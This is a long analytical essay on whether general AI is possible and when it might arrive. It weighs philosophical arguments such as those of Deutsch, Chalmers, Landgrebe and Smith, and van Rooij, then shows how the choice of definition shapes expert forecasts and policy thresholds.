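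A success is most informative when a dead-end approach would probably not have produced it. Success on a task that a system's developers never prepared it for is better evidence than success on one they spent years on. The evidence is also stronger if earlier methods failed at the task for a reason that people understood, such as the need for common sense in Bar-Hillel's sentence about the pen, or if sceptics had said in advance that the method could not do it. A high score is weak evidence if the test questions were in the training data, or if the researchers chose the task because it looked easy.

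By these standards, GPT-3's few-shot learning was much better evidence than Deep Blue's chess. Astra's performance on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 is better evidence than a high score on a school exam, unless its training data included similar games.

Several successes can add up to strong evidence, but only if they are reasonably independent. Five independent successes, each with likelihoods of 0.9 and 0.6, would raise an estimate of 50% to about 88%. Five benchmarks that all test the same kind of mathematics might provide little more evidence than one. The starting estimate also matters. A success with likelihoods of 0.9 and 0.2 raises an estimate of 5% only to about 19%, so two people who start with different estimates can agree about the evidence and still disagree about the conclusion.

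The calculation also treats all dead ends as alike, but some routes fail early, as word-by-word translation did, and others might go nearly the whole way before stopping. Suppose a route has a 50% chance of reaching general AI, a 25% chance of stalling late and a 25% chance of stalling early. Suppose also that the probability of a success is 90% if the route reaches general AI or stalls late, and 20% if it stalls early. After one success, the chances of the three outcomes are about 62%, 31% and 7%.

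More successes of this kind will practically eliminate the early stall, but they can never give the route more than a two-thirds chance of going all the way. They are just as likely if the route stalls late, so a person who began by thinking that going all the way was twice as likely as a late stall will always think so. Only success beyond the point of the late stall can separate the two. For language models, this means another record in mathematics or programming may now be less informative than a first success at something they still do badly, such as remembering what they learn in a new job or designing an evaluation that METR's staff would want to use.

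## Reasons to think general AI possible or impossible

The human brain consists of ordinary matter and already does what a general AI would have to do, which is a good reason to think that general AI is possible. Philosophers and physicists have built several arguments on this fact, and none of them depends on the existence of narrow AI. Their opponents argue that no machine could ever do what the brain does, or that building one would be far too difficult.

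### The brain as an existence proof

The simplest argument has three premises:

1. People have general intelligence.
2. Human intelligence comes from the brain, a physical system that obeys the same laws of nature as everything else.
3. If the laws of nature allow one physical system to have an ability, they also allow people to build a system that has it.

If all three are true, general AI is physically possible. The argument would have worked equally well in 1900, before electronic computers existed.

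Anyone who thinks the mind is partly non-physical will reject the second premise. The third looks fairly safe because it concerns only what is physically possible, not what people know how to do. But the only system that works might be another brain. A laboratory that grew one from human cells would prove the conclusion without producing anything most people would call AI.

The argument also supports only as much generality as people have. The brain's ability to learn both cooking and algebra is not evidence that a system could solve every computable problem. If Goldfeder and colleagues are right that people are specialists, the brain shows only that a machine could have the same specialities, though such a machine could still do all the work that people do.

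### Deutsch's argument from physics

To get from brains to computers, we need a further premise. David Deutsch supplies one in his essay "Creative Blocks", which the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in an abridged version. His argument is roughly this:

1. The brain does only what the laws of physics require it to do.
2. Whatever the laws of physics require an object to do, some program on a general-purpose computer can emulate in as much detail as we like, given enough time and memory.
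3. Therefore some program can do everything that a brain does.

The second premise is stronger than the universality of counter machines, which leaves open whether some physical objects do things that no computer can imitate. Deutsch thinks the known laws of physics rule out such objects.

Conscious Entities' *Why no AGI?* (2015), a blog post about his essay, remarks that he could have argued from the brain alone: if the brain can produce general intelligence, it seems natural that a machine could too. This argument is simpler, but its conclusion is weaker, because the machine might have to be very unlike a computer.

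John Searle rejects the step from brains to computers. He points out that people once compared the mind to a steam engine and later to a telegraph system, and he thinks the computer is just the latest metaphor. Deutsch replies that universality is not a metaphor, because it follows from the known laws of physics.

Searle's better-known objection is that an imitation may lack what matters about the original. A perfect simulation of a stomach, for example, will not digest a sandwich. But this depends on what we simulate, since a simulated calculator that adds 17 and 25 really gets 42. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, argues that thinking is more like calculation than digestion because it works on information, and that emulating such a process can amount to carrying it out.

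Even if a program could work in principle "given enough time and memory", it may also need more of them than anyone could ever provide. To track 300 particles with two possible states each in full quantum detail, an ordinary computer may need to store 2³⁰⁰ numbers, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A quantum computer would avoid this problem, and Deutsch and most of his colleagues doubt that the brain's special abilities depend on quantum computation.

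Deutsch's confidence is not based on narrow AI. In the same essay, he wrote that the attempt to build AGI had made "no progress whatever" in six decades. He also thought that only one idea might be missing. Humans can create explanations and apes cannot, so he reasoned that the instructions for this ability must lie in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. However, those differences may work only in combination with everything that a chimpanzee's brain already does, which AI developers might also have to reproduce.

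### Chalmers's argument from emulation

David Chalmers defends a stronger conclusion, that people will probably build human-level AI if nothing stops them. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gives two arguments for it. The first is about emulation, meaning a simulation of the brain's internal processes that is detailed enough to reproduce roughly how a person behaves:

1. The human brain is a machine.
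2. We will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If we emulate it, there will be AI.
4. Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

"AI" here means a system at least as intelligent as an average person, and "before long" means within centuries. A defeater is anything that stops people from using a capacity they have or would otherwise develop, such as nuclear war, lack of interest or a ban.

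Critics of AI have attacked all three premises:

| Critic | Claim | Disputed premise |
|---|---|---|
| The philosopher J. R. Lucas | Gödel's theorem shows that people can do more than any machine | The brain is a machine |
| Dualists in the tradition of Descartes | A non-physical mind affects what the brain does | The brain is a machine |
| The physicist Roger Penrose | Thinking depends on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce | We will be able to emulate it |
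| Hubert Dreyfus | The brain does not work by applying rules to symbols | We will be able to emulate it |
| John Searle and the philosopher Ned Block | A system could behave just like a person without having a mind | An emulation would be AI |

Lucas's argument starts from the mathematician Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent and sufficiently strong set of rules for arithmetic leaves some true statement unproved. Lucas thought a person could see that the statement was true, and so could always outdo a machine that followed the rules. The usual reply is that the person first has to know that the rules are consistent. Nobody could easily know this about rules as complicated as those of a whole brain, so people may have the same limitation.

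Chalmers replies to Penrose and Dreyfus that, even if they are right about ordinary computers, they accept that the brain is a mechanical system of some kind. People could therefore try to build an artificial system that uses the same quantum or network-like processes as the brain. This reply supports the conclusion that general AI is possible, but not Deutsch's claim that a computer program would be enough.

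He answers Searle and Block by defining intelligence entirely by behaviour. A system that made scientific discoveries and ran companies would transform the world whether or not it was conscious. He thinks there is little evidence for the kind of dualism that would block the argument, though he does not consider the matter completely settled.

The second premise seems the most doubtful, because it moves from what is physically possible to what people will be able to do. Chalmers supports it partly by extrapolating from the steady progress of science, much as people extrapolate from narrow AI to general AI. Attempts to simulate a nervous system give some reason for caution. Biologists published the wiring of a worm with 302 neurons in 1986, but decades later nobody had a simulation that reproduced everything the worm does. The human brain has nearly 300 million times as many neurons.

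### The argument from evolution

Chalmers's second argument is that evolution produced human-level intelligence, and if evolution could do that, people can too, before long. Evolution has no foresight, whereas engineers can plan, test and discard designs that look hopeless. They can also select directly for intelligence, while evolution selects for whatever helps animals leave descendants.

To exclude some objections, he suggests adding that evolution worked "mechanically and nonmiraculously". Someone who believes God guided the process will then reject the first premise. Someone who thinks the process took enormous luck, or a history too complex to repeat, can also resist the argument.

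The objection about luck is serious. Suppose that intelligent life evolves on only one suitable planet in a trillion. Everyone who wonders how easily intelligence evolves will live on one of those planets and find that evolution succeeded there. They would find the same if it succeeded on every second planet. Our existence therefore shows that evolution can produce human-level intelligence, but is poor evidence that evolution does so easily.

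Abilities that evolved more than once are better evidence than those that evolved only once. Crows and apes last shared an ancestor more than 300 million years ago, and both now use tools and solve unfamiliar problems, so this sort of intelligence seems to have evolved at least twice. But human-level intelligence has appeared only once on Earth, and the final step to it may have depended on luck.

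### Landgrebe and Smith's argument from complexity

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argue in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that general AI is impossible. Smith says in the University at Buffalo's announcement, *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022), that machines cannot achieve it even in principle. According to the announcement, they also think nobody can engineer a machine to rival even a crow.

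Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at Smith's own university, sets out their argument in steps:

1. AI applies mathematics to model the functions of the human brain.
2. The brain is a complex system.
3. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software.
4. Nobody can model a complex system well enough to predict its behaviour, for mathematical reasons.
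5. Therefore general AI is impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith use "complex system" to mean a system whose behaviour depends on its long history, rather than only on the last step or two, and about which information is lost by averaging over time and space. Turbulent water is one of their simpler examples. They also argue that any approximation will drift away from reality exponentially. If a weather forecast starts with an error of a thousandth of a degree and the error doubles every day, it will be wrong by a full degree after ten days.

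Their fourth premise conflicts with Deutsch's view that a computer can emulate any physical process. They reject Chalmers's premise that we will be able to emulate the brain.

Rapaport objects that they use "cannot" to mean both that no known mathematics can model complex systems and that no possible mathematics could. Their evidence supports only the first claim, but their conclusion requires the second. They compare their result to the proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. That proof derives a contradiction from the assumption that such a program exists, and they give no such proof for the brain.

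Smith told the University at Buffalo that overcoming the barriers to general AI would take a mathematical revolution greater than the invention of calculus, and said, "We are not holding our breath." Landgrebe and Smith's book also cites the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as authorities who thought such a revolution impossible. Rapaport answers that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined calculus either. This is a good reply to the claim that success is impossible, but a weaker one to the claim that we should not expect it, because if many able mathematicians have failed at a problem, that is some evidence that it will stay unsolved for a long time.

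His objection to the third premise seems more damaging. Two people with human-level intelligence can have very different brains and abilities, so a machine only has to fall somewhere within the human range, without copying anyone. It also doesn't have to work the way a brain does, just as two programs can sort the same list of names using different methods.

This reply also greatly weakens the point about growing errors. A simulated storm may soon differ from the real one, but it can still behave like a storm. Similarly, an emulated brain might think of lunch when the original was thinking of a holiday, and after a week the two could have entirely different plans. The emulation would then be useless for predicting what the original person will do next, but it could be just as intelligent.

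Landgrebe and Smith sometimes hold AI to a standard that people don't meet. They say that a self-driving car needs the kind of reliability that only mathematical proof can provide, but human drivers regularly have accidents. They also list steam engines among the complex systems that mathematics cannot fully analyse, yet engineers build steam engines. Rapaport adds that every mind has to leave most of the world out of its model in order to act. Someone crossing a road attends to the approaching bus, not to the number of leaves on each tree, so an incomplete model can be what an intelligent system needs.

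The progress of language models has undermined one part of Landgrebe and Smith's book. They thought that nobody could even begin to collect enough data to train a neural network to respond appropriately to any given conversation as a whole. Rapaport noted in 2023 that ChatGPT arguably already responded this way, although he did not think that it understood what it was saying. Its developers had trained a network on a vast amount of text, without emulating a brain or finding a new kind of mathematics. Landgrebe and Smith can point out that such models still make mistakes, but a model can make mistakes without falling below the human range.

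Rapaport compares the argument to a claim that people can reach the moon only by ladder, and that no ladder is long enough. Dreyfus's joke about climbing trees is similar, but Rapaport uses his comparison to defend AI, since the failure of one method is little evidence about whether another can succeed.

### Fjelland's argument from life in the world

The philosopher Ragnar Fjelland (2020) argues that general AI is impossible in principle because computers are not in the world, a reason he takes from Dreyfus. He accepts that narrow AI has made impressive progress but denies that deep learning and large datasets have brought general AI much closer.

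His article, *Why general artificial intelligence will not be realized*, relies on the idea of tacit knowledge, or knowledge that people have but cannot put into words. Most cyclists cannot explain how they keep their balance, and most people never learned a rule for how long to hold a stranger's gaze. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Human intelligence depends on tacit knowledge.
2. People acquire this knowledge by having a body, growing up in a culture and acting in the world.
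3. Computers do none of these things.
4. Therefore computers cannot have general intelligence of the human kind.

Fjelland says that nobody can articulate tacit knowledge and write it into a program. That was a strong objection to expert systems, whose programmers depended on what specialists could tell them, but it is a much weaker one to machine learning. Nobody can state exact rules for telling a cat from a small dog in a photograph, but neural networks learned to do it from labelled examples.

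Fjelland can answer that recognising a photograph of a cat is a small part of knowing about cats, which includes knowing that they scratch and have to be fed. A model that learns only from text and pictures may miss some of this wider knowledge. But people have written a great deal about life with a body, and a language model can give sensible advice about comforting a grieving friend although it has never had a friend. Researchers can test how far such second-hand knowledge goes, for example by giving models practical problems whose solutions nobody has described.

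The third premise is true of a program on a server, but it doesn't have to be true of every machine. Alan Turing suggested in 1950 that people might educate a machine much as they educate a child, and Rapaport thinks that an AGI might need to grow up in human society. If a robot spent twenty years among people, Fjelland would need a further reason to say it was still not in the world. So the first two premises, if true, set requirements for a general AI but don't prove that nobody can build one.

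Fjelland's conclusion is also about human-like intelligence. A machine that never had a childhood might not sense when a joke will hurt someone and still outperform people at most paid work. It would then meet the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter without meeting Fjelland's standard.

### A theorem about learning from human behaviour

Landgrebe and Smith lack a mathematical proof, but van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to have one in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They do not oppose the brain argument, and they accept, at least for the sake of the proof, that human thinking is a form of computation and that a machine could therefore do it in principle. But they quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's line that "possible in principle bakes no bread", and they argue against the belief that AGI is inevitable and close.

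They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to produce a human-like AI by machine learning. She can collect as many examples as she likes of what people do in different situations. Her task, which the paper calls AI-by-Learning, is to find a program of limited size that responds to new situations as people might.

Van Rooij and colleagues make this task easier than it would be in reality. Dr Ingenia's data contain no errors, she can use any learning method that anyone will ever invent, and a suitable program is guaranteed to exist. The program also only has to do slightly better than chance. In symbols, it must satisfy

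Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

- A(s) is what the program does in situation s.
- B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s contains those that people might show in that situation.
- |B_s| / |B| is therefore the chance that a random choice looks human.
- n is the length in bits of the description of a situation.
- ε(n) is the required improvement over chance. It may shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than some fixed power of n, such as 1/n².

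Suppose there are 1,000 possible behaviours and people might show any of ten, so a random choice looks human 1% of the time. If n is 100 and the program has to beat chance by 1/n², it must succeed 1.01% of the time. Dr Ingenia's learning method doesn't have to find such a program every time, as long as its chance of doing so is not negligible.

According to their "Ingenia Theorem", this task is nevertheless intractable, meaning that the time required grows too fast for anyone to complete it except in simple cases. At a billion steps a second, a method that takes n² steps finishes in a hundred-thousandth of a second when n is 100, but one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 13 days when n is 50 and 40 trillion years when n is 100. Most human situations take far more than 100 bits to describe.

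The proof works by contradiction and uses an artificial puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives strings of zeros and ones, each with a label that is also zero or one. Either some short, fast program predicts every label perfectly, or no short program predicts them noticeably better than a coin toss. The solver has to say which. This sounds easy, but the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that the puzzle is intractable. The proof then proceeds as follows:

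1. Suppose that Dr Ingenia has a fast learning method that always meets her modest standard.
2. Give it the strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours".
3. Test the program it produces on fresh strings, and repeat the process several times.
4. If the best program does clearly better than chance, answer "perfect". Otherwise, answer "chance".
5. This procedure would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result. So the fast learning method cannot exist.

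"Intractable" here means at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody has found a fast method. Nearly all computer scientists think no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy". They say that building a mind piece by piece would not help, because a fast way to build and combine the pieces would also be a fast way to build the whole.

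### The objection to the theorem

The main published objection concerns the second step of the proof. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) points out that the strings and labels can follow any pattern that a computer can efficiently produce, whereas human behaviour follows particular patterns. Chess players, for example, nearly always make legal moves. A method might therefore learn human behaviour quickly but fail on the strings, in which case there is no contradiction. The proof shows that no fast method can learn everything, which computer scientists already knew.

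A problem that is hard in general can be easy in a particular case. For example, nobody knows a fast way for a delivery driver to find the shortest route through every possible set of towns. But if all the towns lie along one straight road, the driver only has to go from one end to the other.

Guerzhoy also shows that the proof would rule out things machines can already do. If we replace Dr Ingenia's situations with the photographs in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, and the behaviours with the photographs' labels, the mathematics stays the same. The proof would then show that no machine can feasibly learn to classify those pictures, which machines have done since 2012. It would even apply to telling dark pictures from bright ones, which a program can do by averaging the brightness of the pixels.

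Networks learned to classify ImageNet partly because they were designed to detect the same small patterns, such as edges, in every part of an image. Researchers call such a built-in preference for some patterns over others an inductive bias. Children presumably have inductive biases too, since they learn to behave like people from far less data than a language model uses. A proof that machines cannot do the same would have to show that no bias anyone could build into a machine is good enough, and the Ingenia Theorem doesn't address this.

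One could try to repair the argument by saying that human behaviour includes patterns that nobody could learn. For example, people can follow almost any procedure with pencil and paper, including those that produce secret codes. Guerzhoy replies that such a procedure may become much easier to learn if the training data include the intermediate steps. If the data leave out something essential, such as the secret key to a code, the machine will fail, but so would a person. He claims only that the question is still open, not that he has proved machines can learn to behave like people.

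Van Rooij and colleagues expected readers to wonder how the theorem could be true when AI systems are so impressive. They answer that the systems look human only in undemanding tests, and that however much they improve, they will still be "off by light-years" and wrong in exponentially many situations. In their view, anyone who thinks an AI is very human-like has not tested it critically enough. Testing AI more critically may be good advice, but this answer makes their claim hard to refute, because they can blame every success on a weak test.

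Language models are hard to reconcile with this answer because the theorem sets a low standard. Suppose people might continue a sentence with any of 50 words from a vocabulary of 50,000. A random choice would look human 0.1% of the time, whereas a good language model picks a plausible word nearly every time. Van Rooij and colleagues can reply that the theorem concerns how the difficulty grows as situations become more complex, so success at any particular level of complexity does not contradict it. But in that case, the theorem alone cannot show how complex situations must be before machine learning fails.

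It also concerns human-like behaviour, and a system can be capable without behaving like a human. In its best set-up on ARC-AGI-3, Astra needed about half as many actions as the human baseline. If anything, this makes Astra less human-like, but nobody would say it failed to solve the puzzles.

More recently, van Rooij and Guest have focused on whether AI models can explain human thinking. A Radboud University article about their work compares such models to tide tables, which predicted high and low water long before anyone knew what caused the tides. The tables did not explain the tides, and similarly a model that predicts what people do does not explain how they think. This is a good warning to psychologists. But a ship's captain needs only the table to enter a harbour, and an employer who wants a job done may not care whether the system explains anything about the mind.

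### What possibility leaves open

The arguments that general AI is possible are stronger than those against it. The brain is very good evidence that the laws of nature allow human-level general intelligence, and none of the impossibility arguments shows that only a brain can have it. But people who agree that general AI is possible can still disagree about how to build it and how likely it is soon. Deutsch is certain it is possible but thinks language models are the wrong way to build it. Van Rooij and colleagues accept that it is possible in principle but consider it astronomically unlikely in the next few decades.

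Chalmers says his arguments do not show how people will first build such a system. He mentions brain emulation, artificial evolution, machine learning and direct programming, and doubts only direct programming. In 2010 he thought the chance of human-level AI before 2100 was somewhat more than half, but said he would be surprised to see it within three decades. He based these estimates largely on AI's history of repeated cycles of optimism and disappointment, because the existence of brains does not indicate when people will build human-level AI.

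Other existence proofs have been just as little help in predicting how or when people would build something. Physicists worked out in the first half of the twentieth century that the sun shines by nuclear fusion, but nobody yet runs a commercial fusion power station. Birds were evidence for thousands of years that something heavier than air could fly. Many inventors copied their flapping wings and failed, and the Wright brothers succeeded in 1903 with fixed wings and propellers. Rapaport quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin as saying that we can fly even though we still don't understand feathers.

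Narrow AI is relevant to the question of how soon general AI might be built. Someone who wondered in 1902 whether powered flight was a year or a century away could have learned a good deal from the Wright brothers' gliders, but very little more from watching birds.

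## How the choice of line changes forecasts and decisions

Anyone who forecasts when AGI will arrive has to decide what counts as AGI. On the graded view, there is no natural point at which AI becomes AGI, so forecasters have to choose a line, and the date depends on where they put it. People who believe in a real threshold also need a line, because a forecast can only be settled by something outsiders can observe. In 2026, published answers ranged from "it already exists" to 2098, and a good part of that range arose because forecasters were answering different questions.

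### Every task and every occupation

Since 2016 AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences about when machines will be able to do everything that people do. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, gives the 2023 wording of the survey's two versions of this question. "High-level machine intelligence" exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". "Full automation of labor" exists when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. For both questions, AI Impacts tells respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury.

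The table shows the year in which the combined forecast reaches a 50% chance.

| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Not everybody answered both questions. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the one about tasks and 774 the one about occupations.

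The last row comes from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian news site Portfolio reports the survey's medians in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), and says the survey took place in December 2024 but the results came out in September 2026. The 2042 forecast therefore dates from 21 months before Astra's release. About 10% of the nearly 20,000 researchers invited replied, and people at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which the survey drew its sample.

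The gap between the two columns is odd. An occupation consists of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation too. A machine that can find the leak, replace the pipe and calm the customer can do a plumber's job. Machines should therefore be able to do every occupation no later than they can do every task, but the researchers forecast that it will take at least half a century longer.

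Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap to the definitions, saying that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability, but the question explicitly excludes adoption. Grace and colleagues say they don't know the reason. One possible cause is the order of the questions. Before people gave a date for all occupations, they had to give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured a nursery teacher will probably give a later date than someone thinking about "tasks" in the abstract. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, but it is hard to see how this difference could account for 56 years.

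### Definition, framing and arithmetic

A forecast date can change because people are forecasting a different event (an effect of definition) or because they were asked about the same event in a different way (an effect of framing). The surveys include one clean test of framing, which AI Impacts ran in 2023. It asked a random half of its respondents for the years by which the chance of a milestone would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. It asked the other half how likely the milestone was within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. Both groups were given the same definition of high-level machine intelligence, but the first group's answers implied a 50% chance after 17 years, in 2040, and the second group's after 34 years, in 2057.

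The forecast also depends on how the answers are combined. If three people put the chance of some event by 2040 at 10%, 20% and 90%, their mean is 40% and their median is 20%. AI Impacts originally used the mean. Its reanalysis, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, uses the median, fits more flexible curves to the answers, and pools the questions about tasks and occupations because both concern the automation of all human work. With these changes, the same 2023 survey gives 2073, instead of 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. The reanalysis also finds that people have reported the result for tasks far more widely than the one for occupations, so the public has mostly heard the earlier date.

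The surveys are still useful for showing how forecasts change, because a change over time in answers to the same question is better evidence than any single date. The forecast for tasks moved 13 years closer between 2022 and 2023, and even the 2023 framing that produced later dates gave a shorter wait than the combined forecast from 2022.

### The same forecasters with different lines

Asking the same people about several lines helps show how the definition affects their forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", generalists with excellent records at prediction. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports their answers from April and May 2026.

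The panel's definition of AGI is demanding. A commercially available system has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. AGI counts as having arrived when more than half the panel agree that such a system exists. (A footnote to the same post describes the standard as beating "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a different line.)

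The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100 and, if it did, a median date of 2050. The superforecasters' median date was 2047. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, so they aren't directly comparable with the 2047 from AI Impacts' 2023 survey. The experts' overall chance of AGI by 2050 is half of 80%, or 40%. They also gave a 75% conditional chance by 2065, which is 60% overall, so their overall chance reaches 50% around 2057.

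The same experts expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with an 80% success rate by 2030, and the superforecasters expected it by 2028. The forecasts for software are about 20 years earlier than those for AGI, and differences in who was surveyed or when cannot explain the gap.

Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, has two long-running questions about general AI. Each requires a single system to pass every test on a list.

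| | "Weakly general AI" | "First general AI system" |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A text-only Turing test | A two-hour Turing test with text, images and sound, in which the judges try to expose the machine |
| Examinations | 90% on puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, and the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American school exam | At least 75% on every subject in MMLU and 90% on average |
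| Other skills | Exploring all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play | 90% on programming problems of the kind used in job interviews, and assembling a complicated model car from its instructions |
| Median date, late July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |

About 1,800 people had forecast the first question and 1,900 the second, according to Metaculus's list. The model car presumably accounts for much of the four-year difference, since it is the only test that needs something like hands.

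Whether a system crosses the line on these lists can also depend on details that have little to do with ability. To meet the "weakly general" standard, a system must have had fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data. A language model trained on most of the internet may have had far more, so it could be excellent at mathematics and still not qualify.

Under a looser definition, AGI may already exist. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers about AGI, defined as systems that do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks they were not trained for. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% thought such systems already existed and another 24.3% expected them within two years. The survey is small, so it is weak evidence of what researchers in general believe, but its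 definition is clearly much easier to satisfy than one that requires "every task".

Sarma and colleagues note that people who share a definition still often reach very different conclusions about timing, even when they have similar training, work in the same organisation and look at the same data.

### How far the date moves

If a quantity grows at a steady exponential rate, we can calculate how much a change of line delays the date:

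delay = doubling time × log₂(new line / old line)

Suppose one person will call a system AGI when it can complete tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours, and another will do so only when it can complete tasks that take 160 hours, or about a month of full-time work. The second line is ten times as high, which is about 3.3 doublings. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, the second person waits about 13 months longer than the first, or about 23 months longer if it doubles every seven months.

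| Change of line | Delay if task length doubles every 4 months | Delay if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 16 to 32 hours | 4 months | 7 months |
| 16 to 160 hours | 13 months | 23 months |
| 16 to 2,000 hours (a working year) | 28 months | 49 months |
| 50% to 80% success, task length unchanged | 9 months | 16 months |

The last row assumes that a model's 80% time horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon, roughly the ratio that METR found.

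Two people who disagree about whether 16 or 160 hours counts as AGI may therefore differ by only a year or two in their forecasts. That gap matters a great deal to a company deciding this spring whether to hire, but makes almost no difference to a government planning its universities for the 2040s.

The calculation depends on steady growth. If task length levelled off at 100 hours, the first person would still see AGI more or less on schedule and the second would never see it. A high line is more exposed to this risk than a low one because growth has more time to slow before AI reaches it.

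The choice matters even more when the lines concern different abilities. Progress on long software tasks is little help in predicting when a robot will assemble a model car, so we can't use a doubling time to get from one date to the other. The forecast also depends on whether a definition requires "most" abilities or "every" ability. Suppose that machines reach human level at ten abilities in 2025, 2026, 2027, 2028, 2030, 2032, 2035, 2040, 2050 and 2070. A definition that requires half the abilities puts AGI in 2030, one that requires nine puts it in 2050, and one that requires all ten puts it in 2070. Under the strictest definition, the forecast depends only on when machines reach human level at the last ability, and forecasters may have different abilities in mind.

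All these dates would fall close together if a system crossed a real threshold and then quickly gained nearly every other ability, or if AI sped up AI research in a fast enough feedback loop. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect such a loop. Their line is the "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In November 2026 all of them said it would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed AI down substantially.

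They changed the date but kept the same line, because METR found, largely from evidence that outsiders cannot see, that progress at Anthropic had sped up. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that even among people who fear extreme risks from AI, most think these risks are more likely a few years away than a few months.

### Forecasting a quantity

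People who hold the graded view can avoid much of this trouble by forecasting a number. They can ask how long a task AI will be able to complete by a certain date, instead of asking when AGI will arrive.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel also forecast the longest 80% time horizon that METR would have measured by the end of 2026. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, at 3 hours and 6 minutes. That exceeded the public's forecast and nearly reached the experts', with more than seven months left in the year.

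The experts' mistake seems to have been expecting progress to return to its older, slower rate. Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months is a doubling about every seven months, which was METR's original estimate of the long-run trend. A doubling every four months would have given more than six hours by the end of the year. A forecast that AGI will arrive in 2050 could be just as wrong, but nobody would find out for decades.

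*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* makes a similar forecast about ordinary work. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) took more than 6,000 text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's descriptions of occupations and collected over 60,000 judgements of AI output from experienced workers. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, models succeeded roughly 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If recent trends continue, Mertens and colleagues expect success rates of 88% to 97% on most such tasks by 2030. They found little sign of abrupt jumps in particular groups of tasks, which makes the extrapolation somewhat safer.

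Even a graded measure depends on thresholds that people choose. The time horizon here uses 80% success, and Mertens and colleagues count an answer as a success if its quality is "minimally sufficient", so a manager who wants good work will have to wait longer. The required success rate matters a lot near the top of the scale. If success rose from 60% to 70% in those five quarters and continued along the same logistic curve, it would reach 90% in about 2029 and 99% in about 2036. An employer who can check the output might be happy with 90%, but a hospital that cannot check it might need 99%.

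The measure can also change, as it did when METR replaced its set of tasks, so a forecast of "the time horizon at the end of 2026" has to specify which version of the tasks it refers to. This is inconvenient, but much easier than specifying what general intelligence is.

### Why decisions still need lines

Many decisions have only two outcomes, such as whether a company releases a model or whether a partner in a contract has a right to a payment. To base such a decision on a number that rises smoothly, somebody has to choose the point at which the answer changes. The European Union's AI Act of 2024, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. The figure has no special significance in computer science, but it lets a developer work out in advance whether the rule will apply.

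OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous capabilities, has two such lines. In the 2025 version, a model has "High" capability if it could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and "Critical" capability if it could create unprecedented ones. For cyberattacks, a model is High if it can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, and Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model, and while it is still developing a Critical one.

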